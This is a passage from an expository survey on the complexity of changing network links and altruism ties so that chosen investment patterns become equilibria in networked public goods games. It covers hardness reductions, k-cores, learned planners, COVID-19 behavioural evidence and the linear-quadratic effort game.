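A planner with only a few possible meetings can avoid this difficulty. For each combination of meetings, the planner can treat the links they would create as already existing, run the matching algorithm to find the cheapest remaining changes, and add the cost of the meetings. Ten possible meetings would require 1,024 runs, which is manageable. But each additional one doubles the number of runs, so this method would not work for a city with hundreds of possible meetings.

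The planner must also know the payoffs, or at least the investment degree sets. The method treats all the numbers in a set as equally good, even though an agent may be almost indifferent at some of them. A cautious planner can therefore shrink the sets. The S-shaped agent in the earlier table invests with one or two investing neighbours, but if the planner requires the marginal benefit to exceed the cost by at least 2, the agent's set contains only the number two. With S-shaped benefits, the smaller set is still an interval (or empty), so the same algorithm applies. The smaller sets may require more expensive changes, and sometimes no graph satisfies them.

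Finally, the method works only when actions are binary. If agents instead choose how much effort to make, the number of investing neighbours alone no longer determines what they do. Even with binary actions, the method guarantees only that the target is an equilibrium of the new graph, which may have others.

### Heuristic and learned search

If the target is "at least r agents invest", the planner has to choose the set of investors as well as the links, and this version of the problem is NP-hard. On a small graph, the planner can try every set and use the two-step method to find the cost of each. Twenty agents have about a million possible sets, far fewer than the number of possible graphs. On a larger graph, the planner could start with one set, swap agents in and out, and keep the swaps that lower the cost. This might miss the best set, but the planner would know the exact cost of every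 set it tried.

Another option is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high rewards. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) survey its use on graphs in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*. They report that it has beaten other methods on problems that lack a good exact or approximate algorithm, but mostly did worse than specialised solvers on heavily studied problems, such as finding large independent sets. These results suggest that a planner has little reason to use it for the targets that matching already solves, but it looks more promising for group prices and "at least r" targets.

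Little of the learning research has addressed these problems. The survey separates work that optimises a graph's structure from work that optimises what happens on a fixed graph, and puts network games in the second group. *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (2021) looks for good equilibria of the best-shot game without changing any links. For future work on link changes, it suggests simulating how agents would respond to each set of changes and searching for the set that brings them closest to the goal. This would also account for which equilibrium the agents reach, which the matching method ignores.

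Some planners trained by machine learning change links to promote cooperation in general, rather than to reach a chosen equilibrium. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) cites one by McKee and colleagues (2023), which recommends changes to people's social connections. The 2026 paper's own planner allocates resources instead.

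Chen and Heydari (2024), in *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, trained a planner on simulated groups of 10 and 20 agents who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent starts as a cooperator or a defector. After each round, with some probability, it looks at one neighbour and copies that neighbour's behaviour if the neighbour earned more. The planner may add or remove one link per round and must keep the network connected. To reduce the number of options, the planner picks one agent, then a second, and changes the link between them. With 20 agents, this means two choices among about 20 options each instead of one choice among 190.

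Across 1,000 test runs in each setting, this planner achieved higher total payoffs than random changes or a learned planner that picked links in a single step. With 20 agents, the single-step planner did about as well as random changes. The results provide less evidence about changing behaviour, however. When the probability of copying was zero, no agent could change its behaviour, so all of the gain came from changing who met whom. When it was one half, the planner slowed the spread of defection, and 10 of 13 cooperators remained at the end of the run that Chen and Heydari illustrate. When agents always considered copying, every cooperator in the illustrated run had become a defector by the middle of the game, and the planner could only make the network sparser.

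No choice of links could have made cooperation a Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of −0.5, and one who defects against another defector gets −3 instead of −4, so defecting always gives a higher payoff. Some cooperators survived because agents copied successful neighbours instead of choosing their best response. If the agents had switched to best responses, every agent with a neighbour would have defected.

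## When is finding the right links computationally hard?

The matching method finds the cheapest link changes when the planner names exactly who should invest and every investment degree set is an interval. Kempe and colleagues proved that the problem can become NP-hard if either condition fails.

| Benefit function | All agents invest | Exactly the set S invests | At least the set S invests | At least r agents invest |
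|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Convex | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| S-shaped | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any non-decreasing function | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The polynomial-time results hold for any prices, and the hardness results hold even when the planner has very simple options, such as only adding links or only removing them.

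The hardness proofs are reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time method for turning each instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for the new problem would therefore give one for the old problem too.

### Why naming the investors helps

For "at least S" with concave benefits, Kempe and colleagues start from the independent set problem, which is to decide, given a graph H and a number q, whether H has q agents with no links among them. They add two agents, Gina and Tom. Gina has links to Tom and to everyone in H, and Tom has no other links. Everyone except Gina plays the best-shot game, investing only if no neighbour does. Gina invests if at most q of her neighbours do. The planner wants Tom to invest, doesn't mind who else does, and cannot change any links.

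Tom invests only if Gina stays out, and Gina stays out only if at least q + 1 of her neighbours invest. If Tom invests, he is one of those neighbours, so at least q agents in H must also invest. None of those agents has an investing neighbour, so they form an independent set, meaning no two of them are linked.

Conversely, if H has an independent set of q agents, we can extend it to a maximal one. When the members of the maximal set and Tom invest, Gina has at least q + 1 investing neighbours and stays out, and everybody else is also making a best response. So Tom invests in some equilibrium exactly when H has an independent set of q agents.

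Suppose H is a ring of five agents. If q is 2, there is an equilibrium in which Tom and agents 1 and 3 invest. If q is 3, there is no such equilibrium, because any three agents on the ring include two neighbours. In the only equilibrium, Gina invests alone.

If the planner had instead asked for "exactly Tom, 1 and 3" to invest, seven counts of investing neighbours would have been enough to answer. The problem is hard because we have to find out who else should invest, and with 100 agents in H there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups. The same difficulty arises when the planner can change links, because the matching method gives the cost for only one group at a time.

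### Thresholds and cliques

With convex benefits, where each agent has a threshold, "at least S" and "at least r" are easy if the planner can't change any links. The planner starts with everyone investing and repeatedly removes any agent who has too few investing neighbours, until there are none left to remove. The remaining agents are the investors in an equilibrium. They include the investors of every other equilibrium, because no agent could be the first of those investors to be removed while all the neighbours who invest in that equilibrium are still there. The planner only needs to check whether this largest equilibrium contains S, or has at least r investors.

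Kempe and colleagues use the independent set argument to prove that "at least r" is hard for both concave and convex benefits, even on a fixed graph. The peeling procedure shows that this argument is wrong for convex benefits. Their table is still correct, but with convex benefits the difficulty comes from choosing the links.

The hardness proof for "at least S" with convex benefits starts from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains q agents who are all linked to each other. Suppose the graph has five agents and q is 3. We add 15 newcomers, all linked to one another. Each agent invests only if at least 17 of its neighbours do, each new link costs 1, and the budget is 45. The planner wants all the newcomers to invest.

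Each newcomer has 14 links and needs three more to reach 17. The newcomers are already linked to each other, so the new links must go to original agents, and these 45 links use up the whole budget. They help only if the original agents they reach also invest. If every newcomer links to the same three original agents, each of those three has 15 investing neighbours and needs two more. They can only get these from each other, so the plan works exactly when the three form a clique. Spreading the 45 links over four original agents would give each about 11 on average, plus at most three from one another, for a total of about 14 instead of the 17 needed.

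This proof depends on the budget. If new links were unlimited, the planner could link everyone to everyone, and if that failed, no graph would work.

### Sets with gaps

Even getting all agents to invest is NP-hard when investment degree sets can skip two or more numbers in a row, because the problem then includes the hard cases of the general factor problem. Cornuéjols proved that these cases remain hard when the graph is planar (we can draw it without crossing links) and every agent has two or three links.

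A second proof, in the appendix to Kempe and colleagues' paper, shows how gaps cause the difficulty. It uses the vertex cover problem, which we can picture as deciding whether q guards can watch every corridor in a museum. Each corridor joins two rooms, and a guard in a room can watch every corridor that leads to it.

The network game has one agent for each room, one for each corridor, and a manager. Each corridor agent has links to the two room agents at the corridor's ends, and the manager has links to all the room agents. The planner can remove links for free but cannot add any.

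- The manager invests if at most q neighbours do.
- A corridor agent invests if one or two neighbours do.
- A room agent with d corridors starts with d + 1 links, and invests only if either none or d + 1 of its neighbours do.

For everyone to invest, each room must keep all its links or lose them all. The manager limits the number of rooms that keep their links to at most q, and each corridor must have a link to at least one of these rooms. The guards therefore go in the rooms that keep their links. If the room agents' sets were intervals, a room could keep only some of its links, and the game would no longer represent the museum.

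The other three targets include "all agents invest" as a special case, in which S contains everyone or r equals n, so they are NP-hard too.

### Does the game have an equilibrium at all?

A planner might first want to know whether the existing network has any pure equilibrium. Deciding this is NP-complete in general. Maiti and Dey (2020) proved in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game* that it remains NP-complete when every agent has exactly three neighbours and there are only two types of agent. One type invests unless all three neighbours do, and the other invests if at least one neighbour does.

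The problem is hard because some agents in the network want to do less when their neighbours do more, while others want to do more. It would be easy with either type alone. A game with only the first type has downward-closed sets, so best responses lead to an equilibrium in polynomial time. The peeling procedure finds an equilibrium when all agents are of the second type.

Identical agents do not necessarily make the problem easier. In *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, Yang and Wang (2020) found and corrected a mistake in Yu and colleagues' original proof for identical agents. In their version, agents are indifferent when exactly three neighbours invest and otherwise prefer not to invest. A group of agents can therefore be the investors in an equilibrium if and only if each member has exactly three links to the others, and finding such a group is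 NP-hard.

That proof relies on indifference, but Gilboa and Nisan showed that the problem can be hard without it. Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, then settled every case in which agents are identical, are never indifferent, and do not invest when more than some fixed number of their neighbours invest. In these cases, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which anyone invests, unless the set of numbers of investing neighbours at which an agent invests is empty or downward-closed.

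Deciding whether a fixed graph has an equilibrium in which anyone invests is hard for many of the intervals for which choosing links is easy. Suppose every agent invests exactly when one or two of its neighbours invest. The planner can quickly find the cheapest link changes that let everyone invest in equilibrium, but deciding whether anyone can invest in equilibrium on a fixed graph is NP-complete. Choosing links is easier because the planner has already decided who will invest.

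If there is no upper limit, the problem can be easy even when the set has many gaps. Suppose agents invest exactly when an even number of their neighbours do. Papadimitriou and Peng pointed out that the equilibrium conditions are then linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which a computer can solve quickly. Klimm and Stahlberg proved that the problem is hard if the pattern stops, for example if agents invest when zero or two neighbours do but never when more do.

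### Networks on which equilibria are easy to find

Yu and colleagues give separate polynomial-time algorithms for complete graphs and trees. On a complete graph, an agent's number of investing neighbours depends only on the total number of investors and whether the agent invests, so the algorithm tries each possible total. On a tree, the algorithm starts at the outermost agents and works inward. For each agent, it builds a table of the actions the agent could take for each action of its parent, then uses these tables to build the parent's own.

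Yang and Wang extended these results to networks made of groups whose members are all linked to each other and share the same outside neighbours, provided the links between groups don't form any rings. They also covered graphs with small treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has a treewidth of 1, and a complete graph of n agents has a treewidth of n − 1.

For a fixed treewidth, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the treewidth. Maiti and Dey showed that the exponent stays constant if agents also have few neighbours. They also proved that identical agents always have a pure equilibrium on paths, rings, complete graphs and complete bipartite graphs (two groups, with every possible link between the groups and none within them). In some of these equilibria, nobody invests.

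All of these games assume that an investment benefits every neighbour. This fits vaccination, but people can wear a mask around some contacts and not others. *Edge-Binary Public Goods Games* (Hamm and de Lima, 2026) therefore lets each agent decide separately for each of its links whether to contribute. An agent's benefit depends on the total number of contributions that it and its neighbours make on the links they share.

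In this version, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even on planar graphs where nobody has more than four links. It is also hard on complete graphs, where the same problem is easy for the ordinary game. On graphs of any fixed treewidth, it takes polynomial time.

Even three identical agents in a line, A, B and C, may have no equilibrium. Each contribution costs 1, and an agent's benefit is 2 if its links have one to three contributions and 100 if they have four. Only B, in the middle, has enough links to reach four.

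- If A and C both contribute, B contributes on both links to reach four. A and C can then stop without losing any benefit.
- If only A contributes, B already has a benefit of 2 and cannot reach four alone, so it contributes nothing. C then has no contributions on its link and wants to start.
- If neither contributes, B contributes on one link, and the agent on the other link wants to start.

### Small budgets

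Finding the right links might be easier when the planner can make only a few changes. Parameterised complexity is the study of whether a problem becomes manageable when one number, such as the budget B, is small, even if the network of n agents is large. Ideally, the running time is some function of B multiplied by a fixed power of n, but researchers believe that no algorithm with such a running time exists for W[1]-hard problems.

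*Network Design for Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (2022), a manuscript that names no authors and appears to be unpublished, studies link changes in this way. It proves that finding changes that make "all agents invest" an equilibrium is W[1]-hard, with the budget as the parameter, when sets can have gaps, even if every change costs 1.

The proof again looks for a clique. Suppose each agent in a network has four links, and we want to know whether three agents all know each other. We add three helpers, each linked to all the original agents but not to each other, so every original agent now has seven links. The original agents accept seven links or two, and each helper must lose exactly three. (The manuscript misprints the formula for the lower number, which would give zero here.)

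The helpers must lose nine links in total. An original agent who loses one of these links must either get a replacement or drop to two links. The solution with the fewest changes is to find three original agents who are all linked to each other, then cut their nine links to the helpers and the three links among themselves, which makes 12 changes. If no such trio exists, every solution takes more than 12 changes, so a planner who can determine whether 12 changes are enough can also determine whether such a trio exists.

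The manuscript also gives a simple algorithm that tries every combination of up to B changes. Its running time is n^O(B), which is polynomial for any fixed budget B, but the method soon becomes impractical. With three changes, there are about 1.1 million combinations for 20 agents and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for 1,000 agents.

The manuscript says that this algorithm works for all versions of the problem, which cannot be right unless P equals NP. After each combination of changes, the planner still has to check whether the new graph supports the target. This check is easy for "all" and "exactly S", and peeling makes it easy for "at least S" and "at least r" when benefits are convex. But when benefits are concave, the problem is NP-hard for "at least S" and "at least r", even with a budget of zero.

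### Adding links to enlarge the k-core

The manuscript shows that when all agents have the same threshold, getting at least r of them to invest is equivalent to a known graph problem. The k-core of a graph is the largest group of agents in which everyone has at least k links to other members. To find it, we repeatedly remove anyone who has fewer than k links to the agents still present. This is the peeling procedure from above with every threshold set to k, so the k-core is also the largest equilibrium. *Network Threshold Games* credits Gagnon and Goyal (2017) with this result.

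*Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder* (Chitnis, Fomin and Golovach, 2013) describes the k-core as what remains of a social network after people with too few active friends leave. In an example it takes from Thomas Schelling, people stand in a line and each stays only if at least two neighbours stay. The two at the ends leave, then their neighbours leave, and so on until nobody remains. A single link between the two ends would have kept everyone. Because everyone starts out active, the people who remain after the others leave one by one form the k-core.

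Edge k-Core is the problem of adding at most B links so that the k-core has at least r members. Fomin, Sagunov and Simonov (2020), in *Building large k-cores from sparse graphs*, report that Chitnis and Talmon proved in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard for k = 3. This result supplies the missing hardness proof for "at least r" with convex benefits. Edge k-Core is also W[1]-hard even when the threshold k, the number of new links B and the required core size r are all small.

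Fomin and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for forests, which are graphs without rings. If a forest has at least k + 1 agents, the number of new links needed to give everyone at least k is

½ × Σᵢ max(0, k − dᵢ), rounded up,

where dᵢ is agent i's current number of links. Each new link can serve two agents who are short of one, and in a forest the planner can always arrange the links so that almost none are wasted.

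For six agents in a line and k = 3, the two at the ends are each two links short and the other four are each one short. The total shortage is eight, so the planner needs four new links. If the planner needs only four of the six to invest, it can choose four in a row. These four are six links short in total, counting only links among themselves, so three new links are enough. The algorithm finds the group of at least r agents with the smallest total shortage.

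In other graphs, the planner may need more links than the formula gives. If the only two agents short of a link are already linked to each other, one new link cannot help both, so the planner needs two. But Fomin and colleagues proved that when the total shortage is large enough compared with k, the planner never needs more links than the formula gives. This helped them find an algorithm that is efficient when the treewidth and k are small, whatever the budget. An earlier algorithm by Chitnis and Talmon also needed the budget to be small.

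Choosing whom to pay to stay is no easier than choosing which links to add. In Schelling's line, the planner could pay the two people at the ends instead of linking them. Chitnis and colleagues report that choosing the best people to pay takes polynomial time for k = 2 but is NP-hard for every higher threshold. Even guaranteeing a reasonably good choice is NP-hard. They proved that the problem remains hard on planar graphs where nobody has more than k + 2 links.

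### What hardness means for real networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so these results do not show that finding the right links is hard for any particular school or village. The proofs rely on contrived networks, such as one where Gina knows everybody and has exactly the right threshold. A planner with a few dozen agents, or with a good idea of who should invest, may never encounter a hard case.

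Hamm and de Lima argue that many practical networks relevant to public goods games have small treewidth. This is plausible for roads or pipes, but less so for close social groups. A class of 30 pupils who all mix with each other has a treewidth of 29. Chitnis and colleagues cite an algorithm for choosing whom to pay. Its running time includes the factor 3^w × (k + 1)^(2w), where w is the treewidth. For k = 3, the factor is about 110,000 when w is 3 and about 6 × 10⁴⁸ when w is 29.

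Heuristics may still do well. Yu and colleagues designed one that finds approximate equilibria and reported that it was highly effective in experiments. Zhou and colleagues developed heuristics for Edge k-Core in 2019, but also proved limits on how closely any polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to approximate the best solution. How well the optimal changes can be approximated for the other hard targets is largely unexplored, and the 2022 manuscript lists this as an open question.

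Maiti and Dey point out that if finding an equilibrium is intractable, people may not find one either, which makes equilibrium a doubtful prediction of their behaviour. A planner who has chosen links for a named set of investors at least knows that an equilibrium exists, and could tell the agents what it is.

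## What if the planner changes who cares about whom?

So far, each link has represented the material effects of one agent's actions on another. People also care about some of those they affect, and a planner may be able to influence whom they care about without changing who meets whom. Yu and colleagues studied this in their 2021 paper on altruism design. Their model has a fixed interaction graph and a second graph, the altruism network, which represents how much each agent cares about the others. The planner changes only the altruism network.

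### How concern changes a decision

Write aᵢⱼ for the weight that agent i gives to agent j's benefit. The payoff of agent i becomes

Uᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ) − cᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ, nⱼ)

where the sum runs over i's neighbours in the interaction graph. The first two terms are the ordinary game, except that an agent's own investment may now be worth more or less to it than a neighbour's. The sum leaves out the neighbours' costs, because i has no influence over them. Agent i therefore invests if

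(i's own gain from investing) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × (j's gain from i's investment) ≥ cᵢ.

Suppose wearing a mask gives Ann a benefit of 4 but causes her 7 in discomfort. Her colleague Bob gains 8 if she wears it. Without altruism, Ann leaves the mask off, because 4 is less than 7. If the planner gets her to give Bob's benefit a weight of ½, wearing the mask is worth 4 + 4 = 8 to her, which is more than 7, so she puts it on. Leaving aside her concern for Bob, Ann is now 3 worse off than before, but the two of them together are 5 better off.

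Caring about someone affects Ann's decision only if that person gains from her investment. So in the best-shot game, no amount of altruism can make "all agents invest" an equilibrium if the graph has any links. When everyone invests, an agent with neighbours can stop investing without depriving anybody, since each neighbour already provides the good for itself. On the star from the first section, a planner could reach this target by removing interaction links but not by adding altruism links.

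### Changing concern by degrees

If the planner can strengthen or weaken concern by any amount, linear programming finds the minimum-cost changes in polynomial time. A linear program minimises a total cost subject to conditions in which each unknown is multiplied by a fixed number and the results are added up. The conditions for investing have this form because the target fixes who invests, and therefore how much each neighbour gains from one more investor, so only the weights are unknown. Interaction links don't fit this form so easily, because adding one changes how many investing neighbours the agents have, and therefore the gains.

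Linear programming can also handle a campaign that affects many people at once, such as a public appeal or a community meeting. The matching method for interaction links could not assign a cost to such a campaign, but here the unknown is how much to spend on it. The approach works for any specified set of investors. For agents who should not invest, the inequality is reversed, so the planner may have to weaken their concern for a neighbour who would benefit.

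### When changes are all-or-nothing

Many campaigns cannot be scaled down. For example, Yu and colleagues point out that a one-second advertisement is not very effective. So they also study a version in which the planner either adds an altruism link or doesn't, and every link has the same weight.

Suppose the mask now costs Ann 9. Her own gain is 4, so she needs another 5. She has three colleagues, and if she has an altruism link to one of them, she counts half of that colleague's benefit as her own.

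| Colleague | Gain if Ann wears the mask | What the link adds for Ann | Price of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Carol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Dan | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the planner could buy fractions of links, up to full strength, it would buy all of Bob's and a third of Carol's, for about 6.3. If it had to buy whole links, the best choice would be Carol's and Dan's, for 7. A planner that kept buying the link with the best value for money would choose Bob's and then Carol's, and pay 9.

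This is the knapsack problem, the task of choosing items that reach a required total value at the lowest total price. It is NP-hard, so the planner's problem is too, even if the altruism network starts empty and the target is for everyone to invest.

The hardness is fairly mild when links are one-way, meaning that Ann can care about Bob without Bob caring about Ann. Each link then affects only one agent's decision, so the planner can solve a separate knapsack problem for each agent and add up the costs. Knapsack problems are hard only when both the values and the prices can be very large numbers. If the values are small whole numbers, the planner can consider one link at a time and record the cheapest way found so far to reach each possible total. For Ann, the planner needs to track only the totals from 0 to 5.

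When the numbers are large, rounding them gives an approximation. For any ε > 0, Yu and colleagues can find a solution that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time polynomial in the number of agents and 1/ε. A planner willing to accept a cost up to 1% above the minimum can therefore solve the one-way problem efficiently.

An exact solution is also practical if nobody has many neighbours. *On Binary Networked Public Goods Game with Altruism* gives an algorithm whose running time grows with 2^(Δ/2), where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. When Δ is 40, that factor is about a million. The same paper proves that the problem is NP-hard on trees, where agents can have very many neighbours, even when all agents have identical payoffs. Identical payoffs don't help much because agents with different numbers of investing neighbours can still gain different amounts from one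 more investor.

### Why mutual concern is harder

If concern is always mutual, a link that makes Ann care about Bob also makes Bob care about Ann, whether or not that helps the planner, so the separate knapsack problems are no longer independent.

Suppose six residents and two wardens all interact, and the planner wants everyone to invest. The residents would gain 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 from one more investor. They already care about each other, but each will invest only if it also cares about a warden. A warden will invest only if the gains of the residents it cares about total at least 20. Each new link costs 1 and the budget is 6.

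Every resident needs a link to a warden, so the six links must go to six different residents. The planner must then divide the residents between the wardens so that each group's gains total exactly 20. Here the gains split into 6, 6, 8 and 6, 7, 7. With hundreds of residents and a third as many wardens, this is the 3-Partition problem, which is NP-hard even when the numbers are small. One-way links would avoid this problem, because both wardens could care about the same three residents.

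If the planner wants everyone to invest, it can still keep the cost to at most slightly more than twice the minimum. It solves the one-way version approximately and then makes every link mutual. The extra concern can only make people more willing to invest. The one-way version costs at most twice as much as the mutual one, because the planner could replace each mutual link with two one-way links.

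For other targets, Yu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any altruism network works is NP-hard, however large the budget. Suppose the planner now wants the residents not to invest, and each resident would invest if it cared about more than one person. The wardens must still invest, and each needs to care about residents whose gains total 20. The planner again has to divide the residents among the wardens, this time because each resident can have only one link.

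The mutual problem becomes easy if every agent gains the same amount from each investing neighbour, because then only the number of people an agent cares about matters. If Ann needs another 5 and each link adds 2, she needs at least three links. The planner can use the matching method from the section on cheapest link changes, with an infinite price on links between people who don't interact. Yu and colleagues state this result for the case where everyone should invest, but their proof covers any target, because keeping someone from investing sets a maximum number of links instead of a minimum.

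Changing altruism links to bring about a chosen equilibrium can be harder than finding an equilibrium on a fixed graph. *On Binary Networked Public Goods Game with Altruism* proves that, on trees and complete graphs, choosing the altruism links is NP-hard, while deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists still takes polynomial time. With interaction links, the planner's task was often the easier of the two because the investors were specified in advance.

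### Other kinds of concern

People may care about others in different ways. Li, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Altruism, Collectivism and Egalitarianism*, compare three.

- An altruist gives a weight between 0 and 1 to the benefit of each person it cares about, as in the model above.
- A collectivist gives full weight to the benefit of every neighbour in the interaction graph.
- An egalitarian considers only the person with the lowest benefit among those it cares about, and gives that benefit a weight between 0 and 1.

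The table shows how hard it is to find changes to the network of concern that stay within a budget and make a target an equilibrium. The results are the same whether the target is to have everyone invest or to maximize total welfare.

| Motive | One-way links | Mutual links | Mutual links, interaction graph a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Egalitarianism | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
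| Collectivism | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Egalitarianism is easier for the planner than altruism because there are no sums to balance. When links are one-way, the planner can take each of an agent's neighbours in turn, suppose that neighbour is the worst off of those the agent cares about, and find the cheapest changes that make this true and lead the agent to the right decision.

However, persuading an egalitarian to care about more people can backfire. Suppose the mask costs Ann 7 again, and her wearing it raises Bob's benefit from 2 to 10. If Ann cares only about Bob, with a weight of ½, she gains 4 from her own benefit and 4 from Bob's, so she wears it. Suppose the planner then persuades her to care about Eve too, whose benefit would rise only from 1 to 2. The lowest benefit among the people Ann cares about is now 1 without the mask and 2 with it, so her gain falls to 4.5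 and she takes the mask off. An altruist's gain would have risen to 8.5, so she would have kept it on.

Li and colleagues also state that whenever the planner can solve the egalitarian problem in polynomial time, it can solve the altruistic one too. Their proof shows that changes that work for egalitarians also work for altruists, but not that these are the cheapest changes or that egalitarian solutions exist whenever altruistic ones do. In the example with Bob, Carol and Dan, links to Carol and Dan were enough for an altruistic Ann. An egalitarian Ann needs to gain 5 from her concern but could gain at most 4, half of Bob's 8.

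The results for collectivism are easy for a different reason. Collectivists already care fully about all their neighbours, so the planner has no useful links to add and only needs to check whether the target is an equilibrium. A target that maximises total welfare always is, because when a collectivist switches action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as total welfare does, so nobody can gain by switching.

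Finding that outcome may still be hard. In the best-shot game, it is the smallest group of investors that gives everyone access. This is called a minimum dominating set, and finding one is NP-hard. Collectivists also may not reach it on their own. Li and colleagues give an algorithm in which everyone starts by not investing and agents take turns choosing their best response, and they suggest that it can maximise welfare. But on the star from the first section, if the leaves move first, all three invest and the centre stays out. No agent can then raise total welfare by switching alone, although welfare would be higher if only the centre invested.

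### Is concern easier to change than contact?

Yu and colleagues turned to altruism because they think interaction is often difficult to change. In a pandemic, people choose whom they meet, and even a lockdown may fail if they don't comply, unless the authorities enforce it more harshly than the public will accept. Yu and colleagues suggest that appealing to people's concern for others could be much easier. They give no data on either point, but later research on COVID-19 is relevant to both.

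Strict rules did reduce contact a great deal. *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19* surveyed British adults just after the first lockdown began in March 2020. Those adults reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, compared with 10.8 before the pandemic. *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gimma, Munday and colleagues, 2022) found that the daily average for adults under 60 stayed between 2.4 and 4.9 over the following year. Some of the drop may reflect fear of infection rather than the rules, and the surveys relied on people's memories.

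Milder rules did much less. *The impact of local and national restrictions in response to COVID-19* found that England's "Rule of Six", which limited the size of gatherings, reduced contacts outside work and school by only 0.25 a day. Closing bars and restaurants early had no measurable effect. A lockdown also affects many links at once, so it is poorly suited to a planner who wants to add or remove particular ones.

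The evidence on concern for others comes mostly from studies of messages about protecting them. *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives* found that such messages increased people's intention to get a flu vaccine, and attributed about a third of the effect to prosocial motives. But *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk* (Grimani, Antonopoulou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 36 randomised trials, suggests that the effects are small. Messages that mentioned loved ones strengthened people's intentions to protect themselves and others by about 0.09 standard deviations, and the reviewers had low confidence in that estimate. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* found that advertisements in several countries with slogans such as "Protect lives in your family" did little to encourage vaccination.

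The closest thing to a field test of adding altruism links is a 2021 Swedish trial with 8,286 participants, reported in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* by Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues. One group had to list four people who would benefit if they got vaccinated. Their stated intention to get vaccinated rose by 2.2 percentage points, but actual vaccinations rose by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.36). Paying people about $24 to get vaccinated, which lowers cᵢ in the model, raised vaccinations by 4.2 points from a base of 71.6%.

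The trial does not rule out that concern for others increases vaccination. The P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to 4.4 percentage points for the list's effect, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the payment's. The list also cost much less than the payments, which came to about $430 for each additional vaccination because everyone who got vaccinated received the money. An altruism link changes behaviour only if it pushes someone past the threshold for investing, so people may have come to care more without acting on it.

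These studies suggest that appeals to concern are cheaper and more acceptable than strict limits on contact, but have much weaker effects. None measured whether one person came to care more about another, which is what the planner in the model has to control.

There may also be a limit to how much people can care. Yu and colleagues suggest a model in which each new altruism link weakens an agent's existing ones. If the weights Ann gives to her three colleagues could total at most ½, she could gain at most 4 from caring, by caring only about Bob, and no campaign could get her to wear the mask that costs 9.

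## What do link changes do when agents choose how much effort to make?

So far, each agent has either invested or not. But many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how long to study, how much to spend on research or how many burglaries to commit. In these cases, a link change raises or lowers efforts instead of reversing a few decisions, and it can affect agents far from the link.

### The linear-quadratic game

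Much of the work on effort in networks builds on a game from Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*. In the version that Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, use, each agent i chooses an effort xᵢ of zero or more and receives the payoff

uᵢ = θᵢxᵢ − ½xᵢ² + δ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over i's neighbours. The first term is the agent's private return, and θᵢ is its private incentive. The second is the cost of effort, which rises faster and faster. The third makes effort more rewarding when neighbours work harder. The number δ is positive and measures how strong this effect is, so actions are strategic complements.

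The agent's best response is

xᵢ = θᵢ + δ Σⱼ xⱼ.

In equilibrium, this equation holds for every agent at once. Let G be the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The solution is then

x = (I − δG)⁻¹θ.

On the path 1–2–3, with δ = 0.2 and θ = 1 for every agent, agents 1 and 3 each choose an effort of 1.30 and agent 2 chooses 1.52, for a total of 4.13.

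When every θ is 1, an agent's equilibrium effort equals its Katz-Bonacich centrality, which counts the walks that start at the agent and weights a walk of k steps by δᵏ. Agent 1 has one walk of no steps, one of one step (1–2), two of two steps (1–2–1 and 1–2–3), two of three steps, and so on. Its effort is therefore 1 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.008 + … = 1.30. Walks matter because agent 1 responds to agent 2, who responds to agents 1 and 3, who respond to agent 2 again, and each response is multiplied by δ.

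This sum is finite only if discounting shrinks the weight of longer walks faster than their number grows. The largest eigenvalue of G measures that growth, and Ballester and colleagues proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium if δ times this eigenvalue is below 1. The eigenvalue is √2 for the path and 2 for a triangle. If δ were 0.6, adding the link that turns the path into a triangle would therefore destroy the equilibrium, because the agents would keep spurring each other on without limit.

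As long as the condition holds, a link change moves the only equilibrium there is, and the planner does not have to worry about agents settling on another one. Agents who repeatedly choose their best responses also converge to it from any starting point. (With strategic substitutes, there may be several equilibria.)

### A link is worth an incentive

Suppose the planner adds the link 1–3, which closes the path into a triangle. Each agent now has two neighbours, so each effort solves x = 1 + 0.4x, which gives 5/3. Total effort rises from 4.13 to 5. Agent 2 gains no link, but its effort rises from 1.52 to 1.67 because its neighbours work harder.

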